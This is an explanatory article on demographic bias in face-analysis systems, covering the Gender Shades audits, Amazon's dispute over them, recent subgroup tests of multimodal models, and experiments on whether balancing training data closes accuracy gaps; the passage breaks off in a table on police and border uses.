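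The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group got training data with a realistic sampling flaw that made it unrepresentative of the population. A second group got data without the flaw. The other two groups got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also got a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for a skewed sample. To check for discrimination, the researchers had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for sex.

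Flawed data were the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives. The reminder improved accuracy mostly by making predictions less erratic rather than less biased. The paper reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs performed worse than those of engineers who had only seen the reminder.

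Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. They also found none for engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test about gender and careers.

Mixing male and female engineers improved accuracy because two men's programs tended to make similar errors, while a man's and a woman's did not. Suppose the errors of two programs have the same variance V, a measure of how widely they spread, and a correlation of r. If we average the two predictions, the variance of the error is V(1 + r)/2. With a correlation of 0.6 that is 0.8V, and with no correlation it is 0.5V. But averaging cannot remove an error that both programs share. If both have learned from the same skewed sample to underrate women by four points, their average will do the same, so a mixed team can be more accurate without being any fairer.

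This is good evidence against the idea that women will write less biased code simply because they are women. Women were 29 percent of the participants, or about 115 people. The evidence about Black and Latino engineers is much weaker, because they were only about 5 percent of the participants. That is some 20 people, or five in each of the study's groups, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

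The sample also complicates the word "majority" in Buolamwini's term. The engineers were 52 percent East Asian, 28 percent white, and 15 percent Indian. Women and people of color together therefore made up at least 72 percent of the sample, not far below their share of young Americans. The participants were not a random sample of the industry, though Cowgill and colleagues describe them as only slightly more diverse than American software engineers in general. "Homogeneous" is therefore a poor description of such a workforce, even though it has few women and very few Black or Latino people.

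More important, every engineer in the experiment was given the data. Face datasets left people out when somebody chose to use public figures or set a minimum number of photographs, and no participant had to make such a choice. Participants also couldn't discover a fault by trying the program on their own faces, as Buolamwini did. A better test of her claim would have teams of different makeup assemble their own datasets for the same task, and then compare who was in the data and how large the errors were for each group. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment by 2026.

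## How an average score hides errors on undersampled groups

Developers usually sum up a system's performance on a benchmark in one accuracy figure, which counts every test case equally. The overall error rate E is then the sum, over all subgroups, of each subgroup's share of the benchmark (s) multiplied by its error rate (e):

E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

A subgroup that makes up 5 percent of a benchmark can add at most 5 percentage points to the overall error rate. A system that failed on every member of that subgroup, and on nobody else, would still be 95 percent accurate.

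Each group's share of a benchmark also influences which errors seem worth fixing. Darker-skinned women make up about 5 percent of IJB-A and lighter-skinned men about 60 percent. On a benchmark with those proportions, lowering the error rate for lighter-skinned men by one percentage point raises the average score by 0.6 points, while the same improvement for darker-skinned women raises it by 0.05 points. A team competing on the average score therefore gains twelve times as much from reducing errors for lighter-skinned men.

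Researchers can reveal errors that an average score hides by reporting a separate error rate for each group, which they call disaggregated evaluation. If they sort people by two or more traits at once, such as sex and skin type, the evaluation is also intersectional.

### The Gender Shades audit

After her TED talk appeared online, Buolamwini tried her profile picture in four demos of face-analysis software. Two did not detect a face, and the other two labeled her a man. She could not tell from one picture whether her features were the cause, so she set out to test a larger group of faces.

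Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament: 437 from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland. They looked for parliaments with high shares of women and combined African and Nordic countries to cover both ends of the range of skin color. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labeled the portraits by sex and Fitzpatrick skin type. They determined sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type.

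Darker-skinned women make up 21.3 percent of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0 percent, lighter-skinned women 23.3 percent and lighter-skinned men 30.3 percent. These shares don't match the world's population. If 25 percent of people are lighter-skinned, a proportionate benchmark would be 37.5 percent darker-skinned women.

Breaking down the scores on IJB-A by group would not have been enough, because it includes only 22 darker-skinned women, too few for a precise measurement. Software that mislabels 21 percent of such women would usually make between one and eight mistakes on 22 of them, so the measured rate could be anywhere from 5 to 36 percent. On the benchmark's 271 darker-skinned women, the measured rate would normally be within five percentage points of the true rate.

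In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells Face++. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Asian and Western countries tended to work better on their own populations. The table shows the results they published in February 2018, given as the share of each subgroup that the software mislabeled.

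| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 87.9% |

All three gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 percent, and none exceeded 0.8 percent on lighter-skinned men. In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini said the rate reached 47 percent for some of the women with the darkest skin types, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

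The figures for Microsoft and IBM agree with the formula, but the four error rates for Face++ give an overall accuracy of 90.8 percent, slightly above the published 90.0.

The next table shows how much the mix of faces affects Microsoft's average score. It applies the same four error rates first to the benchmark's own mix and then to the rounded proportions of IJB-A.

| Subgroup | Error rate | Share of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | Points added to overall error | Share in an IJB-A mix | Points added to overall error |
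|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 21.3% | 4.43 | 5% | 1.04 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 25.0% | 1.50 | 15% | 0.90 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 23.3% | 0.40 | 20% | 0.34 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 30.3% | 0.00 | 60% | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 6.33 | | 2.28 |

If the test group had IJB-A's mix of skin types and genders, the software's accuracy would rise from 93.7 to 97.7 percent, although it would still mislabel one darker-skinned woman in five. With the world's proportions, accuracy would drop to 89.7 percent if 25 percent of people are lighter-skinned. These calculations keep each group's error rate fixed. In a real test on IJB-A the error rates would change too, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits do.

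Sorting Face++'s results by skin type alone would have been misleading. Its error rate for darker-skinned people was 16.5 percent, but that average combined 34.5 percent for women with 0.7 percent for men, slightly lower than its rate for lighter-skinned men. It labeled about 93 of the 271 darker-skinned women as men, but only about two of the 318 darker-skinned men as women. If dark skin simply made faces harder to classify, one would expect mistakes in both directions, unless the software tended to label unclear faces as male.

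Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the gap. South Africa's portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones, and its parliament had the widest range of skin types. On the South African portraits, the error rate for darker-skinned women was 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 percent for Face++ and 33.1 percent for IBM, all close to the full results. Microsoft's classifier made no errors on the other South African portraits. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the comparison is rough because only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women.

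Buolamwini connected these findings with her term at the time, writing in the project's published questions and answers, current "as of February 6, 2018," that companies with global ambitions "are not reaching undersampled majorities." This written use predates the Stanford reports of October 2019 by more than a year and a half. Her benchmark covers only part of the undersampled majority, because it includes no countries in Latin America or in Asia, where most people live.

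### The follow-up audit

Buolamwini sent her results to the three companies in December 2017. The following August, she repeated the test with Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Microsoft now mislabeled about 1.5 percent of darker-skinned women, but IBM still mislabeled about 17 percent.

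A second audit also covered two companies that the first had left out, Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66 percent and Kairos's was 6.60 percent, but their error rates on darker-skinned women were 31.37 and 22.50 percent. When each subgroup's error rate is weighted by its share of the test set, errors on darker-skinned women account for roughly three quarters of each company's overall error.

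The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicly naming companies makes them act. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. IBM told Buolamwini that it had already spent nine months on its new version. One of the people who worked on that version told MIT News that it was not specifically a response to her paper, though IBM had tried to address her questions directly. Megvii had not replied to her by February 2018, yet its Face++ improved the most on darker-skinned women.

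To improve their software, the companies had to change their training data, their methods or both. A test set can't fix software, though some press accounts give the impression that this one did. Buolamwini had not given the photographs to any company before the second audit, but the first paper contained enough detail for others to collect the same portraits, and IBM made its own copy of the test. A company could have tuned its software to these faces, so the improvement might be smaller on others.

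Both audits may also understate the problem. The second counted mistakes only among faces that the software had detected, so it would have left out the two demonstrations that found no face in Buolamwini's picture.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon sold its face software, Rekognition, to police agencies, so the new results received more attention than a test of gender labels might otherwise have. In January 2019, Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the paper misleading in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

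Wood's main objection was that the audit had tested the wrong task. Rekognition's facial analysis predicts attributes such as sex or whether someone is smiling, while its face recognition matches one picture with another. Wood wrote that the two use different technology and training data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed in its *Note to Press* (2019) and criticized journalists for confusing the two.

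Buolamwini replied that developers should check every face-analysis system for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. That spring, AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter. DevClass reported that they argued Raji and Buolamwini had wanted to show the need for rigorous intersectional testing and had not claimed to measure the accuracy of face recognition.

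Wood was right that guessing a person's sex and matching faces are different tasks, and the paper's stated aim of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products" had left it open to his objection. A 31 percent error rate in guessing the sex of darker-skinned women doesn't mean that the software will match 31 percent of them with the wrong person. But it shows that Amazon was selling a product whose overall accuracy hid a large fault, which gives customers a reason to ask for subgroup results on its other products.

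He also wrote that the researchers had tested an outdated version. They ran their test in August 2018, and Amazon made what he called significant improvements in November. Those changes could explain why Amazon got better results later, but the researchers tested the version that was on sale at the time.

The third dispute was about the confidence scores that the software attaches to its answers. Amazon recommended that police rely only on face matches that scored at least 99 percent, and Wood complained that the researchers had not stated their threshold. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, one of Amazon's police customers, undercut this defense when it told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

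A high confidence threshold can also make a biased system look accurate. The follow-up audit found that IBM's software had an error rate of about 17 percent on darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.46 percent in its own copy of the test because it counted only answers above 99 percent confidence. If software mislabels 17 of 100 women and a threshold removes 40 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, two mistakes remain among 60 answers. The error rate falls to 3.3 percent, but 40 women get no answer. In the first audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would discard more of the darker-skinned women's results.

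AWS also said it had tested gender classification on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. An error rate near 31 percent among 1,000 African American women would have been obvious. Either the November version was far better, or Amazon used easier photographs or a strict threshold. Wood's post doesn't include the images or the error rates, so outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

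In a separate test of face recognition, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at a 99 percent confidence threshold. This result is reassuring about false matches, but it doesn't show how often the software failed to recognize the right person, an error that a high threshold makes more likely.

Greater accuracy would not remove some of the concerns in the researchers' open letter. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* quotes the letter's warning about "automation bias," the tendency to trust a machine's decision more than it deserves. The signatories also objected to software that offers only the labels male and female. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues in which commercial services, including Amazon's,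 did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify nonbinary people at all. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark could not have exposed these failures because it uses the same two labels.

### The vendors' undisclosed training data

Undersampling in training data is an inferred cause of the errors in Gender Shades. None of the three companies' documentation mentioned what data they had used, and Buolamwini told the House oversight committee that without disclosure "we simply do not know." Many people nonetheless cite the study as proof that undersampling causes errors. For example, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes the failures as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices."

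It is reasonable to infer that undersampling contributed to the errors, because the public face datasets of the period contained few darker-skinned people and the companies publicly credited better training data for much of their later improvement. But IBM said that its new version had both different data and different recognition capabilities, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from the data. After the updates, all three companies' systems still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

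Buolamwini and Gebru, more cautious than many who cite them, suggested that skin color might not be the direct cause of the errors, because it can go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data. For instance, a program that had learned to associate long hair with women might mislabel short-haired women whatever their skin color. They also noted that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. To separate these causes, researchers need experiments in which they control the training data.

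Researchers can no longer settle the matter by repeating the audit on the original products. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, IBM has stopped making face-analysis software, and Microsoft announced it would retire gender classification in 2023. The League no longer distributes the benchmark's photographs because European privacy law protects many of them, but it planned to release the companies' original answers.

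### Subgroup testing in 2025 and 2026

Disaggregated evaluation is now familiar, but developers do not do it routinely. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released general-purpose models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. One of their seven categories was "disparate performance," meaning results that vary between groups of people. Across all seven, they found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

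In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures helped a product gain users or meet legal requirements. Outsiders can measure error rates, as Buolamwini did, but Reuel and colleagues point out that only developers can say with authority where their data came from. Information about training data, which was missing in Gender Shades, is therefore still often missing.

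Tests of recent models give mixed results. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) evaluates four models from 2025 that accept text, images, audio and video. On one collection of faces, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the sex of 94.2 percent of women and 99.2 percent of men. Each group had 120 samples, so the model made seven mistakes on women and one on men, a difference that could be due to chance. Google's smaller Gemma 3n was slightly more accurate on women (99.2 percent) than on men (98.3 percent).

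These error rates are far below the 20 to 35 percent for darker-skinned women in 2017, but the comparison is rough because the photographs differ and the newer figures combine all skin types. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, however, was right only 48.8 percent of the time on a second collection, no better than guessing.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three specialized gender classifiers still varies by race as well as sex. Two of them, FairFace and DeepFace, are the programs that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used to count faces in LAION-5B. The faces in this test came from an image generator, so the results may not carry over to photographs of real people.

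Gaps on other tasks vary in size and direction. *SONIC-O1* (2026) tested eight models on audio and video recordings. When the models summarized recordings, all eight scored differently for Black and Asian participants, and five still did when recordings on the same topics were compared. Five models did better on recordings of women than of men. On another task, most racial differences were negligible but still statistically significant, because a large enough sample makes even a tiny difference detectable.

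*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine small open models on deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Some inaccurate models appeared fair only because they had high error rates for every group. A model that fails on 30 percent of each group has no gap between groups, yet it is worse for everyone than one that fails on 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of another. Developers therefore need to report each group's error rate as well as the difference between groups.

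Öztürk and colleagues also found that the groups with the most errors varied by model and benchmark, and often differed from those in studies of older systems. In Elobaid's results on the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 94.5 percent of pairs for both Black women and white men, the nearest equivalents to the subgroups with the highest and lowest error rates in Gender Shades. A test of only those two groups would have found no gap, but the model's accuracy for Asian women was 80.1 percent.

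## Whether adding data closes the accuracy gap

Buolamwini told Congress in May 2019 that better balanced datasets can lead to more accurate models, but that nobody could assume more inclusive training data would remove the disparities by itself. Controlled experiments support both claims. To test whether a shortage of training data causes errors, researchers train the same program on data with different mixes of people and compare the results.

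### From few examples to more errors

When every mistake counts equally in training, a group that supplies 50 of 1,000 images has little influence on how training adjusts the model. Those adjustments shape the model's features, the patterns it extracts from an image before it gives an answer. Face recognition software turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Training moves lists from the same person closer together and lists from different people further apart. If the training images include few people from a group, the software seldom has to tell two members of that group apart and may not develop features for doing so. In an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, software whose training pictures include only one Black person would probably associate dark skin with that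 individual.

Giving the 50 images more weight would still leave a small sample. If a hairstyle or type of camera happens to be common among them, a model can treat it as typical of the whole group. The error of a simple average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the error with 50 images is typically more than four times as large as with 950.

The shortage matters less if what the model learns from other people also applies to the group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, expressed this in a formula for a group's expected error:

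error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The σ term shrinks as the group's own sample grows, and the τ term shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of who is in it. The exponents p and q set how fast each term shrinks, and δ is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower. If engineers train a separate model for each group, τ is zero because data from other groups can't help. If group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model handles it correctly, σ is zero and the mix of groups in the data makes no difference.

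Suppose σ² and τ² are both 1, p and q are both one half, and the floor is 2 percent. If a small group has 400 examples in a dataset of 10,000, its error is 1/√400 + 1/√10,000 + 0.02, or 8 percent. The table shows how this error changes with the data.

| Training examples (small group + large group) | Small group's error | Large group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 + 9,600 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| 800 + 19,200 | 6.2% | 3.4% |
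| 5,000 + 5,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 9,600 + 9,600 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 5,000 + 5,000, with a floor of 5% for the small group | 7.4% | 4.4% |

Doubling the dataset without changing the mix improves accuracy for both groups but leaves most of the gap between them. Replacing some members of the large group with members of the small group closes the gap but makes accuracy slightly worse for the large group, while adding people to the small group improves accuracy for both. If the small group has a higher minimum error rate, perhaps because its photographs are worse, a gap of three points remains even when the groups are the same size.

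The effect of the mix varies greatly between tasks. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In one, a program classified pictures of animals and vehicles by whether they travel by air or by land. The fitted values imply that increasing the animal pictures from 500 to 5,000 lowers the error rate on animals from about 20 percent to about 7 percent, almost regardless of the number of vehicle pictures. Another program predicted the star ratings of book reviews. Increasing the reviews of history books from 2,500 to 25,000 in a set of 50,000 would lower the average error on them only from 0.538 to 0.536 stars. The floor accounts for 0.41 stars of that error, and nearly all of the rest depends on the total number of reviews.

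These estimates are rough, and Rolf and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as exact. For fantasy books, the fitted floor was close to zero but had a standard deviation of 0.72 stars, which is too uncertain to tell whether a floor existed.

The formula also implies that a low average error doesn't require neglecting small groups. When groups differ only in size, average error is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). If p is one half, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should supply about 19 percent of the data.

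If we apply the same rule to the world population used earlier, in which 25 percent of people have lighter skin, darker-skinned women should be about 34 percent of the training data. The undersampled majority as a whole, meaning women and darker-skinned men, should be about 84 percent. This group is only 40 percent of IJB-A, so a training set with the same proportions would be a poor choice even for a developer who cared only about average accuracy worldwide.

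### Experiments in which balance helps

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained a program to recognize 14 chest conditions, including pneumonia, in X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Every training set had the same number of images, and men and women had equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a difference in results could not come from a larger dataset or from one sex being sicker.

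Programs trained on X-rays from only one sex did worse on the other. Even when the minority sex supplied 25 percent of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than when both sexes supplied equal numbers. Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone, so replacing half of the women's images with men's did not detectably reduce performance on women's images. The general pattern held for a second X-ray collection and two other types of neural network.

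Huber, Boutros and Damer ran a similar test on face recognition in *Frequency Matters* (2025). They used BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset with roughly 300,000 pictures of 7,000 people in each of four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one model on all four groups and four others with one group left out of each, then had each model decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The table gives the error rates on 6,000 pairs from each group.

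| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 7.1% | 6.7% | 4.3% | 6.0% |
| Without African faces | 19.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Without Asian faces | 7.7% | 16.0% | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Without Caucasian faces | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Without Indian faces | 8.0% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 9.8% |

Leaving African faces out of the training data nearly tripled the error rate on them. Error rates for the other groups rose by less than a percentage point, which may simply reflect having a quarter less data. This is strong evidence that excluding a group from training data can greatly raise its error rate, although the shortages in most real datasets are less severe than total exclusion.

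The model trained on all four groups in equal numbers still had an error rate on African faces 1.6 times that on Caucasian faces. The model trained without Caucasian faces had the most even results, but it was less accurate than the balanced model on every group.

### Experiments in which balance is not enough

Face recognition has long been less accurate for women than for men, and many researchers blamed the training data. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) noted that MS1MV2, a widely used training set, was only about 27 percent female. Training on equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gap on high-quality photographs. But the similarity scores for two photos of the same woman and for photos of two different women were still closer together than the equivalent scores for men, which makes women harder to tell apart.

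Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested the explanation more thoroughly. They trained a network 42 times, using two datasets, three training objectives and seven subsets with different numbers of men and women. They then set the cutoff so that one in 100,000 pairs of different people would wrongly match, and measured how many pairs of the same person the software accepted. When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, the software accepted a larger share of these pairs for men in 22 of 24 comparisons.

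Training only on women gave women their best result in 6 of 24 cases, whereas training only on men gave men theirs in 20. With the most accurate combination of dataset and training objective, the gap was smallest when women were 75 percent of the data. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, that more men minimized the gap, but its tables and conclusion show that more women did.) On photographs of white people, raising the share of women from 50 to 75 percent narrowed the gap from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points. Women's match rate rose by only 0.1 points while men's fell by nearly 0.7, so the gap narrowed mostly because the software became less accurate for men.

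Albiero and colleagues balanced MS1MV2 by removing about 1.85 million pictures of men. With the best training objective, women's match rate then fell in three of four tests, even though the number of women's pictures had not changed. On celebrity photographs from the web, it dropped from 25.7 to 22.3 percent. The men's pictures had evidently helped the software recognize women, as the part of Rolf's formula that depends on the total amount of data would suggest.

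Balancing training data by race also gives mixed results. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 racial mixes drawn from the BUPT collection, which Huber and colleagues later used. Each training set had 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. A set with 30 percent African faces and equal shares of the other groups gave more even accuracy across groups than one with 25 percent of each, with the same average accuracy of 75 percent. Training on African faces alone also gave more even accuracy than balanced training.

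The most even result came from a mix of 25 percent African and 75 percent Asian faces. This is an unexpected mix, and luck may partly explain the result because it was the best of 89 attempts. Still, the experiments show that equal shares of each group do not necessarily produce equal accuracy.

Part of the reason may be that a dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can still contain different kinds of pictures of each group. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces in the "balanced" collection filled more of the image than African and Caucasian faces did. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that pictures from the same demographic category do not all help a model equally in telling people in that category apart, and proposes continuous labels instead of discrete ones. Measured bias can also depend on the test data. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy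 Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (2025), the same model for guessing a person's sex showed bias in opposite directions across three datasets that each had equal numbers of men and women.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They took models already trained on a random mix of data and retrained them, varying a group's share of the retraining data from 0 to 100 percent. In a skin-lesion task, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 percent lower when the retraining data included none from that source. In a chest X-ray task, accuracy on older patients was about the same whether or not the retraining data included any.

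The effect of changing the mix of groups in the training data depended on how distinct the groups were in the model's internal representation. When two groups overlap closely there, examples from one are almost as useful for learning about the other. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the fraction of each group that falls in any given region of the representation differs by at most ε. If engineers keep that representation and retrain only the model's final step, changing the mix can alter either group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the limit is four percentage points.

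Alloula and colleagues then retrained two large radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy within those groups by about three percentage points. Different starting points may explain why this seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues. Their model was first trained on everyday photographs, and its only chest images came from the chosen mix, whereas the radiology models had already been trained on more than a million images. Alloula and colleagues also found much stronger effects when they retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, so the mix probably matters most when a model first learns a task.

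They warn that someone could misuse their results to avoid paying for data on marginalized people. They also used broad groups, so even if the balance between white and nonwhite patients makes no difference, the balance among the many groups within "nonwhite" might still matter. The same objection applies to any test that treats the undersampled majority as a single group.

### Other causes of unequal errors

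Training cannot restore detail lost to poor exposure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, darker skin may need different lighting to show the structure of a face, so uncontrolled lighting can cause more errors. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) notes that demographic balance in training data did not seem to equalize accuracy effectively, and therefore focuses on facial brightness in pictures of African American and Caucasian women.

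Hair and makeup affect women more than men in many societies. Long hair can cover part of the face, and a woman who wears makeup in only one of two photographs will look less like herself. But hair and makeup are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Albiero and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which men's scores remained better separated even after they controlled for makeup, hair over the forehead, head position and expression.

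Some differences are not visible to people. Huber and colleagues removed coarse or fine patterns from photographs and measured how much the software's similarity scores changed. Their balanced model depended more on coarse patterns for African faces and more on fine ones for Asian faces. That could help explain why the model was not equally accurate for all groups even though it was trained on equal numbers from each, but the experiment doesn't show that the difference caused the errors.

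More data can also make a model better at reproducing label bias, which is error in the outcomes it learns to predict. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 10 percent of the men who have it and 20 percent of the women, and a program learns from their diagnoses. Extra X-rays of women will help it copy the doctors' judgments, including the missed cases. If the program is also tested against these doctors' diagnoses, its score may improve while the women they missed remain undetected. Rolf and colleagues caution that collecting more data is unlikely to solve measurement problems without other changes.

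Decision thresholds can turn a small difference in scores between groups into a large difference in error rates. Face recognition software reports a match when the similarity score passes a cutoff, usually the same one for everybody. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with the same average in two groups, but the spread is 10 percent wider in one. A cutoff that allows one false match per 100,000 pairs in the narrower group allows about five in the wider one.

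Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that balanced training falls short partly because it can bring the groups' average scores closer together, but false matches come from rare high scores far from the average. They also criticize the common practice of choosing the best cutoff for each group before comparing accuracy. This makes software look fairer than it would be in use, where one cutoff normally applies to everyone.

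### What the technical remedies cost

If engineers can't collect more data, they can give scarce examples more weight. A common formula, which Linghu and colleagues use, sets each example's weight to the total number of examples divided by the product of the number of groups and the size of the example's group. In a dataset with 50 images from one group and 950 from another, each of the 50 gets a weight of 10 and each of the 950 a weight of about 0.53, so both groups have the same total weight.

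Reweighting adds no information and makes the result depend heavily on a few images. If individual errors vary equally in both groups, the weighted average in this example is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 190 images. Oversampling, which repeats the scarce examples, has a similar weakness. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting had little effect on predictions of income or course completion, and increased the error on book ratings.

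Worst-group training lowers the error rate of the group with the highest one, instead of the average error rate. Rolf and colleagues found that it reduced group errors more than oversampling did in both image tasks. Worst-group training also improved overall performance when fewer than a fifth of the skin-lesion images came from patients aged 55 or over. Both methods helped most when a group was very scarce, and neither worked as well as starting with a well-chosen mix of groups. Worst-group training can also concentrate on a group whose errors come from bad labels or poor-quality images. Alloula and colleagues found that some of the groups with the worst initial results barely improved when their share of the data grew.

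Separate cutoffs for each group can equalize false matches without retraining, but they don't make the software better at telling people apart, and the operator must know or guess each person's group. Removing information about race or sex from the features avoids the need to know the group, but Linghu and colleagues note that it often lowers accuracy because that information helps in recognizing people.

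Their own method keeps the information and changes the training. For each face, it finds the ten most similar faces of other people in the same demographic group and pushes them further away, to lower the high similarity scores that cause false matches. They report that this improved fairness more than balanced data did, while overall accuracy remained competitive. The training pictures still need group labels, which are difficult to assign.

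Engineers can generate equal numbers of synthetic faces for every group without photographing more people. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares a model trained on 500,000 balanced synthetic images with one trained on an earlier synthetic collection, Vec2Face. For each model, it divides the highest rate of missed genuine matches in any racial group by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ratio was 1.10 for the balanced data and 1.53 for Vec2Face. The paper reports this as a 40 percent reduction, but the drop is 28 percent. The model trained on balanced data was also less accurate overall, so the gap may have narrowed without recognition improving for some people.

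A small trial can help engineers decide whether to pay for more data. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to 2,500 reviews of each of two kinds of books, one of them history, then used it to choose the mix for a larger collection. On average, this mix gave a lower error for the worst-served group than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But across ten trials for a collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of history book reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 percent. Alloula and colleagues suggest measuring how far apart the groups lie inside an existing model, which indicates where balance is likely to matter but not what the ideal mix would be.

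Companies have narrowed the accuracy gap in commercial products, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from data. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading face recognition systems. Some companies reduced both the difference and the ratio between groups' error rates within two or three years. Others reduced only the difference. For example, if error rates of 2 and 4 percent fall to 1 and 2 percent, the difference halves, but the second group's error rate is still twice the first's.

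## Face recognition by police and at borders

Police forces and border agencies use face recognition to work out who somebody is, and its mistakes can end in an arrest.

Face recognition has two forms. Verification checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveler's face with their passport photo. Identification compares one picture with every photo in a database, as when detectives search custody photos for a face from a security camera. Both usually report a match when the similarity score of two pictures reaches a threshold.

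A false match links pictures of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Who suffers from each error depends on how the system is used, as these examples show. Most of them come from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

| Use | Who bears a false match | Who bears a missed match |
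|---|---|---|
| Entering a building | The owner, because an impostor gets in | The genuine user, who must try again |
| Boarding an aircraft | The airline, which may carry a stowaway | The traveler, who must show papers and, if on a visa, may leave without a record |
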